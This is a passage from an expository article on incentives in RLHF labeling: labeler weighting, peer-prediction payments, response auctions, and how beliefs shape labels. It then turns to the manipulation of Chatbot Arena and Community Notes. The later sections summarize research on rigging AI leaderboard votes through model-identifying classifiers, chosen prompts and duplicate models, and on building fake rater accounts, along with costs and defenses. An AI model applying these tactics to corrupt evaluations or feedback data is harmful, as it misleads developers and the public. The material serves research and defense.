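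Hao and Duan then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer whether radio channels were busy or idle. The recordings covered about 500,000 transmissions on four channels, and the workers' beliefs came from radio measurements of varying quality. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. The new rule achieved a higher win rate than the median, Hedge and three other methods for every size of GPT-2 they tried.

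The win rate is the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly and the original model gets wrong. It doesn't count answers that fine-tuning changes from right to wrong, so a model that corrects 20% of the answers and makes another 30% wrong still scores 20%. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people behave when they could gain influence.

Evidence that labelers seek influence is generally thin. Both papers cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who exaggerate small chances of rain, as an attempt to gain influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead attribute the bias to the public's dislike of unexpected rain. The 2026 paper also cites crowdworkers who lied on screening questions, but they did so to get better-paid tasks.

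### Accuracy and disagreement

In the 2026 paper, the reports concern facts that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as whether a radio channel is busy. The platform can check them afterwards against road sensors or records of spectrum use, but Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such checks. The 2024 paper measures accuracy against customers' choices, so a labeler can be counted as inaccurate merely for wanting something different from most customers.

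Suppose 70 of 100 labelers prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, customers split the same way, and each labeler honestly reports 1 for A or 0 for B. Over many such comparisons, A's supporters have an average squared error of 0.3 and B's supporters 0.7. If α follows the formula for 100 rounds, the minority's share of the weight falls from 30% to about 7% after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50.

Meanwhile, the combined estimate of support for A rises from 70%, which was exactly right, to more than 99%. Its expected squared error increases from 0.21 to almost 0.30, so the plain average is more accurate here than the weighted one. The regret bound still holds because it is relative to the best single labeler, and every labeler here is less accurate than the average of them all.

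The model treats a labeler's own preference as their belief about what customers will choose. When the two differ, the rule rewards the belief. One of B's supporters who knows how customers are divided can keep their weight by reporting 0.7, but the developer then learns nothing about what that person wants. The rule therefore works poorly as a way to give people who disagree a say in the result, though it is good at finding people who can predict customers, which is useful when customers' choices arrive too late to train on directly.

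Labelers can seem inaccurate when they simply have different priorities. In one experiment in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), a simulated labeler called Bob has a label accuracy of about 73%, meaning that about 73% of his labels match those of another simulated labeler, Alice. Both judge responses by the same four criteria, including correctness and verbosity, but weigh them differently. If Alice's labels were the standard, Hao and Duan's rule would reduce Bob's weight because his priorities differ from hers.

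### Spending the influence

Hao and Duan describe labelers who want to pull the result towards their own preferences, but the utility in both papers depends only on weight, not on the combined estimate or the final policy. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that earlier work by Boutilier treats experts with a stake in the decision as a separate problem.

A labeler who cares about the result may misreport to influence it, even if that lowers their weight in later rounds. This deterrent disappears in the last round. In the example, Jonas could then raise the final estimate from 0.50 to 0.57 by reporting 1 instead of 0.8.

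A labeler who wants to misreport doesn't have to wait for the last round if each round contains many questions. With 50 pairs per round and α = 0.2, even the worst possible answer on one pair reduces a labeler's weight by at most 0.4%. A labeler could gain influence by predicting customers well on uncontroversial questions, then misreport on the one political question they care about. If their share of the total weight had reached 90%, as the best worker's did in the simulation, they could determine the estimate on that question almost alone.

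## Paying for careful and truthful labels

A contractor who labels for a fixed fee and doesn't care how the finished system behaves has no reason to read the responses. Suppose each comparison pays 1 unit, and reading both responses takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1 units. A careful labeler then nets 0.9 units per comparison, while one who clicks at random nets 1.

Charging such labelers for influence doesn't help, so the developer needs to pay them for the quality of their labels, even though nobody can look up the right answer to a question of preference.

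Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat paying for labels as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer can't fully observe a worker's effort. Labelers in their model choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They want payment rules to satisfy Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Judging by their names, these require that labelers can't settle into answering without reading, that honesty earns the most when others are honest, and that the payment makes effort worthwhile.

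They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. Their workshop abstract reports no proofs and no tests of payment rules, so the rule's merits remain open.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction rules pay people based only on how their reports compare with other people's (*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, 2022). *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people label pictures of cats and tigers. Half the pictures show cats. Looking at a picture costs a person 0.1, and a person who looks identifies it correctly 90% of the time. Each person receives 1 if the two labels match and loses 1 if they don't.

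If the second person looks and reports honestly, the first person's options are:

| Strategy | Chance of a match | Expected pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Look and report honestly | 82% | 0.54 |
| Don't look | 50% | 0 |
| Look and report the opposite | 18% | −0.74 |

The 82% is the chance that both people are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). Honest work pays best, even though the developer never learns what the pictures show. This holds only if the other person is honest too, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

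### Hiding a minority view

Paying for agreement works here because a labeler who sees a cat thinks the other person probably saw one too. But with preferences, people can know that most others disagree with them.

Suppose Mia prefers answer B to answer A. Before considering her own preference, she thinks the share of labelers who prefer B is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, so she expects it to be 30%. Her own preference is weak evidence for the higher share, so she raises her estimate to 33%. The developer compares her report with that of one other labeler, who answers honestly.

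| Mia reports | Chance of a match | Pay if any match earns 1 | Pay if a match on B earns 1/0.3 and a match on A earns 1/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 33% | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| A | 67% | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Under simple agreement, Mia doubles her expected pay by hiding her preference. If everyone who prefers B does the same, the developer records unanimous support for A and pays every labeler in full.

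The payment rule in the last column corrects this by paying more for matches on the less common answer. Mia's preference for B raises the probability that another labeler also chose B, so honest reporting now pays her the most. It also pays the most for a labeler who prefers A, who gets 1.02 for reporting A and 0.95 for reporting B.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the method that gave peer prediction its name. It turns each report into a forecast of another person's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. If Mia reports B, the developer forecasts a 67% chance that the other labeler will choose A. If she reports A, the forecast is 71%. Mia believes the chance is 67%, so she expects her honest report, B, to produce the more accurate forecast. But the difference in expected squared error is only about 0.002. To make honesty worth an extra 0.1 units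 to her, the developer would have to pay about 44 units for each unit of squared error avoided.

*Carrot and Stick* (2024) notes that Miller and colleagues' method also requires the developer to have full knowledge of the common prior, which is what labelers believed before they considered their own preferences.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking each person for both an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

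score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean, and people also earn a reward for accurate predictions. With many honest labelers, Mia expects a score of about 0.05 for reporting B and −0.06 for reporting A.

All of these corrections assume that labelers start with the same beliefs and then update them based on their own preferences. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, describes the shared prior as the biggest barrier to practical use. The corrections also stop working if everyone knows that the split is exactly 70 to 30. Mia then learns nothing new about other people from her own preference, so she expects the same pay whether she reports A or B. This could easily happen with well-polled political questions.

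Even when a labeler's preference reveals a little about other labelers' preferences, paying for effort can be risky for the labeler. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from each payment in the table's last column so that random clicking earns nothing on average. An honest labeler who prefers A then earns an average of only 0.02 units per comparison. To compensate for reading effort worth 0.1 units, the developer would have to multiply the payments by 4.9. This labeler would then lose 4.9 units on 29% of comparisons, which few contractors would accept.

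### When everyone takes the same shortcut

The two people labeling animals could also agree to call every picture a cat. Without looking at the pictures, they would match every time and each earn 1, almost twice what they would earn by working honestly. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) acknowledges that workers who collude under such a rule can earn more by giving uninformative answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a rule that uses several tasks to make this shortcut unprofitable. It pays 1 if two people's labels match on the same picture, but subtracts 1 if their labels match on two different pictures. People who always report "cat" match in both cases and earn nothing. Honest people match 82% of the time on the same picture and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.32 on average, before accounting for the effort of looking.

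*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which extends this approach to tasks with more than two answers. The mechanism uses the reports themselves to estimate which answers tend to occur together. Under its assumptions, no other equilibrium pays more than honesty, and reports made without effort pay strictly less. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* stresses that such rules assume each person follows the same strategy on every task. A labeler who reads short responses carefully but guesses on long ones would violate this assumption.

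Labelers can also coordinate on a feature other than the quality they are supposed to judge. Suppose two labelers compare pairs of responses and always choose the longer one, which is listed first in half of the pairs. They choose the same position every time they judge the same pair, but only half the time when they judge different pairs, so they earn 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Honest labelers with the same accuracy as in the animal example would earn only 0.32, and they would have to read the responses, which takes more effort than comparing their lengths.

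*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that if people can observe signals other than the one the developer wants, no universal peer-prediction rule can make honesty the most attractive equilibrium in every setting. It recommends checking some reports against the truth and ignoring what other people reported. It also proves that this simpler rule needs fewer checks than universal peer-prediction rules that also use checks.

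For example, suppose careful labelers make mistakes on 10% of checked pairs and random clickers on 50%. If the developer checks 5% of the labels and deducts 5 units for each mistake it finds, careful reading saves a labeler 0.1 units per comparison on average, just enough to make up for the extra effort. Each checked pair must have a right answer, as when one response is plainly broken. These checks can show whether a labeler is reading, but not whether Mia really prefers B.

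### Tests on people's rankings

Some peer-prediction rules deal directly with comparisons and rankings. *Carrot and Stick* tested its payments for comparisons on a dataset of sushi preferences and data from the music service Last.fm. Neither dataset fully satisfied the theory's assumptions, but the payments still gave people a stronger incentive to report truthfully than to misreport.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, score each person's ranking against that of one randomly drawn peer. They use Kendall tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their incentives also hold for people who dislike risk, which matters if payments can vary as much as they did for the labeler above. On simulated rankings and the sushi data, their rule was more sensitive than the alternatives they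 tested.

Paying for agreement between rankings can still penalize a minority. If 70% of people rank a set of responses in one order and 30% rank them in the reverse order, an honest member of the minority can expect a Kendall tau of −0.4 with a random peer. Copying the majority's ranking would raise this to 0.4. A payment that depended only on this measure would give a minority member who knew the split a reason to lie. The people who supplied the sushi and music data also weren't working for these payments, so the tests measure what a lie would have earned but don't show how paid labelers would behave.

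### Learning how much to pay

Paying 1 for each match in the animal example is more than necessary. Han and colleagues calculate that paying 5/32, or about 0.16, for a match and deducting the same amount for a mismatch would give honest labelers an average of exactly 0.1, which is what looking costs them. But setting the payment this low requires the developer to know how accurate the labelers are. If their accuracy is 80%, honest labelers earn only about 0.06 and would be better off not looking. The larger payment is safer when the developer is unsure of their accuracy, because it works at any accuracy above about 66%.

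Han and colleagues propose a method that starts with this protection and reduces it as the developer learns. The developer first buys correct answers from an outside expert and pays labelers for matching them. It then uses their past reports to estimate how likely one person's label is to match another's, and pays for agreement with a safety margin large enough to cover errors in the estimate. The method runs in periods, each twice as long as the one before, and the margin shrinks as the data accumulate.

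With high probability, honesty is each labeler's best strategy in every round if the others are honest. For N labelers and T rounds, the total paid above the cost of the labelers' effort grows in proportion to N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can achieve slower growth in the worst case.

They tested the method in 1,000 simulated episodes of a million rounds each. Three labelers, with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72%, chose among three equally common labels. Looking at an item cost a labeler 0.3 units, and an expert's answer cost 3. No simulated strategy paid better than honesty, whose smallest advantage was about 0.07 units.

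The simulated labelers always reported honestly. At the start of each period, the program calculated what a single labeler could have earned by always giving the same answer or by translating what they saw into a different label. It didn't let labelers discover their own strategies or test whether two labelers could gain by coordinating. The theory also assumes that labelers care only about their pay in the current round, so it doesn't cover anyone who would lie now to influence later payments.

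The initial phase lasted around 100,000 rounds, so the expert's answers cost about 300,000 units, compared with 900,000 for the effort of all three labelers over the full million rounds. That might be reasonable for pictures of animals, but no expert can supply the correct answer for preferences. The later payments need only the pattern of agreement between labelers, but they also require each observation to imply different beliefs about other people's reports. This isn't the case when everyone already knows that opinion is split 70 to 30.

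### An auction for responses

*VickreyFeedback* proposes an auction in which the sellers are language models that supply responses, not people who compare them. Four models each submit a response and a quality score, and the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses and pays both sellers the second-highest score. The theory assumes that longer responses are better.

The experiments simulated the auction, using GPT-4's ratings of existing responses as a stand-in for honest scores. The average pair of responses cost more than in ordinary data collection because higher-rated responses tended to be longer. The auction was more cost-efficient only on a limited budget. It produced the best model with about 15 million tokens (word fragments) of responses, but its advantage disappeared with more data, partly because the chosen responses were less varied.

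The experiments don't test whether sellers would report honestly, and the payment rule gives the runner-up's seller a reason not to. If the two highest honest scores are 10 and 8, that seller can raise the payment from 8 to 9 by claiming a score of 9. A standard auction for two items avoids this by basing the price on the highest losing bid.

### What a truthful label is

Rules that pay labelers for honesty assume that a labeler has a definite answer to report. But the same person might honestly give different answers depending on what they think the system can do.

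Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each of 15 pairs of videos, participants compared a faster drive with a more cautious one. All the driving was legal, but the faster drive left less room for error. Before starting, some participants saw a video of the car driving well, others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither.

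Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the quality checks. They analyzed 138, with 46 in each of three groups. People who saw the crash favored the cautious drives more than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

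Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, to remove careless ones. But the videos may have affected which answers people felt confident about, so the groups may not be entirely comparable. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can affect labels, though it doesn't establish how large the effect would be for a chatbot.

A labeler can honestly give either answer. They might prefer the faster drive as driving, but choose the cautious one because a car that learns to imitate the faster drive might crash. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the ideal label is the one that leads to the best policy the system can achieve after training. In their grid-world simulation, accurate beliefs about the system's control usually helped. When the system made random moves 50% of the time, labels from someone who knew this gave an average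 return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from someone who assumed perfect control. But when the system made random moves only 10% of the time, the false assumption of perfect control worked better, at 3.11 against 1.47.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three studies in which researchers showed people information about the options that is normally hidden, trained them to follow a particular preference model, or reworded the question. All three significantly changed the preferences people expressed, although the researchers weren't trying to change what people valued.

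What counts as a truthful label also depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers. If they extend the designers' judgment, a truthful label applies the designers' instructions correctly, and the designers can check a sample. If they provide evidence about some fact, including a moral or social one, their agreement may help establish it, and peer prediction makes sense. If they have authority of their own over what the system should do, Mia's preference for B counts because it is hers. The developer can then pay her for reading the responses, but has no reason to pay her more for agreeing with someone else.

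Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labelers a representative sample of the system's current behavior before they compare responses. They warn that a developer could manipulate labelers by leaving the system's failures out of the sample. The labels would then be honest but would steer training towards the result the developer wanted. Paying labelers to agree with each other wouldn't expose this, because labelers who had all seen the same misleading examples would tend to agree.

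## Public rating systems: Chatbot Arena and Community Notes

Nearly all the misreporting discussed so far came from thought experiments and simulations. Public rating systems are a good place to look for real cases, because anyone can take part and many participants care about the result. Two well-known ones are Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models, and Community Notes, which selects the fact-checking notes that appear under posts on the social network X.

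### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where people compare chatbots. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous chatbots, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the chatbots' names. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to give each chatbot a score, and ranks the chatbots by score. The scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

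The Arena ranks finished models, so a vote doesn't directly change any model's policy, but developers can also use the data for training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that about 61% of Arena data went to companies with proprietary models, and found that fine-tuning on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test. These findings don't show which commercial developers have trained on the data.

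*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ranking has the weaknesses of the Borda count because it comes from pooled Bradley-Terry scores. A vote can therefore help a model that isn't in the comparison, just as a labeler in the earlier Borda example made A win by lying only about B, C and D.

### How many votes it takes

A dishonest voter has to work out which model wrote each answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that simple classifiers could recognize most of the 22 models tested more than 95% of the time. The researchers then added rigged votes to about 1.7 million past votes in an offline copy of the Arena. Their simulated attacker voted only after recognizing the model it wanted to promote.

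| Starting place | Place reached | Rigged votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker had to enter so many prompts because any one model appears in only 1% or 2% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also rigs comparisons between other models. In simulations that also used about 1.7 million past votes, this attack moved a model up by about 10 places on average over 20,000 new comparisons, compared with about 4 places when the attacker rigged only the comparisons involving that model.

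Those figures are for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess. The average gain was about 5 places when the attacker had access to past votes, and 3 when the attacker had only the public scores.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 rigged votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 were enough to raise many models by 2 or 3. They also tested two methods that don't require anyone to lie about which answer is better:

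- **Choosing the prompts.** A voter can enter prompts that suit a favorite model and then vote honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added votes on prompts in Hungarian.
- **Adding other models.** Someone can submit copies of a model that usually loses to the favorite but beats its rivals. Ten copies raised one model from 19th to 4th, though most models gained between 1 and 7 places.

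Both methods change the outcome without falsifying a label, just as a paraphrased response changed the winner in an earlier example. Combining them raised one model by 45 places.

All three papers used past votes, and none of the researchers cast rigged votes on the live site. Rigging the live ranking today would probably take many more votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, and the live text ranking has more than 5 million votes. At that rate, a gain that took 2,000 rigged votes in their data would take about 100,000 today.

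How easily a model's rank changes depends on how close its score is to its rivals' scores, as well as on the total number of votes. Models just below a cluster with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing 0.003% of the ratings could change which model ranked first. A change of rank may therefore reflect a trivial difference in score, so the number of places a model gains is a poor measure of how much rigged votes would affect a trained model.

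### Defenses that raise the cost

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on the Arena would cost only about $440, mostly for building the classifiers, if the site had no defenses. It already had some, including bot detection and limits on how often people could vote. When the paper came out, the Arena was adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots.

They also suggested rejecting repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to build a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or about $450,000 for the 206,000 prompts in the table. But Min and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set of prompts still worked well enough on new ones for rigging to succeed, so the cost could be much lower.

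Another defense is to flag people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. This catches attackers who vote at random when their favorite model isn't involved, but not those who follow the public ranking in those votes. Huang and colleagues therefore propose adding a little noise to the published scores, so that anyone who copies them can be detected. More noise catches more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate. In simulations by Min and colleagues, attackers who cast about 20% of their votes normally cut the detector's accuracy to 20% while losing less than 15% of their gain.

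Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for models that were unlikely to win based on past results. Even with a strict cutoff, their attacks still raised the target model by 6 or 7 places. This filter also discards honest votes for the model expected to lose, much as trimming badly fitting labels discarded the minority's preferences in the earlier example.

Fleisig and colleagues propose a way of counting votes that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It follows a variant of Borda that awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In their tests, this method reduced the largest gain from adding copies of other models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. To counter skewed prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

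### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes is designed to prevent a large group from controlling the outcome by numbers alone. Users of X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system.

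The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is compared with others. The term fᵤ is the user's position on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, and fₙ is the note's slant on the same scale. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), this scale typically corresponds to political orientation. Finally, iₙ is the note's helpfulness score, which captures support that the match between the user's position and the note's slant can't explain.

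The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to minimize the squared prediction errors plus penalties on large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule, which is to publish a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 80 users have a position of 0.5 and 20 have a position of −0.5. For simplicity, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and there are no penalties. Two notes each get 80 helpful ratings:

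| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Slant fₙ | Helpfulness score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second note | 64 | 16 | 0 | 0.5 |

X would publish only the second note. For each note, the algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings from one end of the scale to the other, and the score depends on the line's height at the center. Another thousand helpful ratings from the larger group wouldn't move the line, so they wouldn't raise the first note's score.

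### Faking agreement

Thirty new accounts could change that result. If they had a position of −0.5 and rated the first note as helpful, 60% of the ratings on that side would be favorable. The note's score would rise to 0.5 and its slant would fall to 0.4, so it would qualify for publication.

Community Notes is vulnerable to manipulation because it infers a user's position only from their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to imitate a particular viewpoint. The accounts' resulting positions ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. A group of such accounts could then rate a chosen note as helpful while appearing to be people who normally disagree.

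The researchers used notes and ratings from X up to January 2025 to calculate how often fewer than ten added ratings could lift a recent note over the 0.4 threshold.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% figure in the paper's abstract depends on accounts having more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. For positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Notes with very low scores were safe from such small groups.

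The paper estimates that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone plans, because each account needs a verified phone number. The estimate doesn't separately count the time needed to build rating histories. At the paper's rate of 5 cents per rating, 100 ratings for each of ten accounts would add $50, although an attacker could spread that cost over several notes.

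Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose all the ratings so far come from users at 0.5 who like the note. If someone at 1 then rates it "not helpful", the fitted line slopes downward towards that person, which makes it higher at the center. The question-by-question voting rules of Wojtowicz and colleagues don't allow votes to backfire this way.

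These results apply only to the core of the algorithm. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in suspicious ways, checks how scores change without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The simulated accounts could meet the last requirement easily because they were designed to appear on both sides.

In response to the research, X added a check that uses only ratings it requested from contributors. If a note's score based on those ratings differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't show the note as helpful. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of accounts about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost from $30 to about $3,000. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but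 also have an interest in its reputation. They report that X put the check into use, but not how well it has worked.

### Keeping helpful notes hidden

Truong and colleagues studied people who try to suppress helpful notes. They ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Because the data were simulated, they knew how helpful each note was supposed to be, which they wouldn't know for real notes, and could count the algorithm's mistakes.

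Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the Community Notes algorithm published only unhelpful ones. The algorithm normally removes raters whose ratings often conflict with its final decisions, but at around 12% the bad raters began to influence those decisions, so the filter stopped removing them. When raters targeted helpful notes with a particular slant, 5% to 20% of the population was enough to suppress those notes.

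Twelve percent of the simulated raters is about 1,300 people, a much larger group than the one needed to promote a single note. The simulation also assumes that these people can recognize helpful notes. It may therefore be more useful as a warning about widespread partisan rating than as an estimate of what a small conspiracy could do.

The algorithm also made many mistakes when all raters were honest. It left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every condition that used a realistic pattern of ratings. In a smaller simulation where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% unpublished. The absence of a helpful note is therefore weak evidence that anyone suppressed it.

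### Training a model to write notes

At present, a false rating on Community Notes mainly affects which notes people see. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes also using ratings to train the language models that write notes. People would still decide which notes to publish.

In reinforcement learning from community feedback, the developer would train a reward model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The reward would be the helpfulness score iₙ calculated from those predicted ratings. A draft that one side liked and the other disliked would receive a low reward, even if most raters were on the first side.

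The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write bland notes, or persuasive notes that contain errors. They suggest rewarding variety as well as helpfulness, and giving raters AI tools to check a note's claims.

The proposal would also give people a stronger reason to manipulate ratings. A group that now has to target notes one at a time could instead mislead the reward model about what a whole side of the debate likes, and so influence notes on posts nobody in the group has seen. X's check on requested ratings wouldn't prevent this unless the developer applied something similar to the training data. Li and colleagues recommend verifying that each account belongs to a different person and limiting any one account's influence, but they don't analyze whether honest rating would then be in a rater's interest.

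### What real people have done

The clearest evidence that people exploit a rule like Borda comes from elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research by Benjamin Reilly on Kiribati, a Pacific island country that uses the Borda count in some elections. He found that people there voted strategically and nominated extra candidates to help their favorites, and that this worked. These tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which uses the variant that gives 1 point for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third.

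There are obvious motives for manipulating the Arena's ranking, but little proof that anyone has done it. A high ranking brings a company publicity, and people also bet on the result. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists a market with $447,000 in trades on which company would have the highest Arena score at the end of 2025. In a note in Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, the Arena's operators reported that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have made money by rigging votes and betting on the ranking. The operators replied that their protections filter out such votes, and the claim remains unverified.

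Companies may also gain an advantage without casting false votes. Singh and colleagues argue that private testing before release and unequal access to data favored some companies. The extent of this problem is disputed, but LMArena welcomed the feedback and promised improvements in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on Community Notes and evidence that contributors there often want to correct their opponents. This is closer to real manipulation, but it's hard to tell a strategic rating from a biased one, because someone who marks down an opponent's accurate note may sincerely believe it's misleading.

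There appears to be no publicly documented case of labelers misreporting their preferences to steer the training of an AI model. This supports the objection that paid labelers have little reason to try. They also have less opportunity than attackers on the Arena, who can choose the prompts, or raters on Community Notes, who can choose which notes to rate. Labelers usually follow the developer's instructions and judge comparisons that the developer chose.

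The objection is much weaker for a model's own users, and a paid labeler with strong views could have considerable influence. In a team of fifty, each person supplies 2% of the labels, roughly the share of rigged votes that moved many models up 2 or 3 places in the small Arena dataset. (A small change in rank doesn't imply a large change in a trained policy, however.)

The lack of documented cases is also only weak evidence that strategic labeling doesn't happen. Developers rarely publish their preference data, so outsiders have little chance of finding strategic labels. Even in published data, an exaggerated preference can look like an honest one, as Ann's did in the earlier example.
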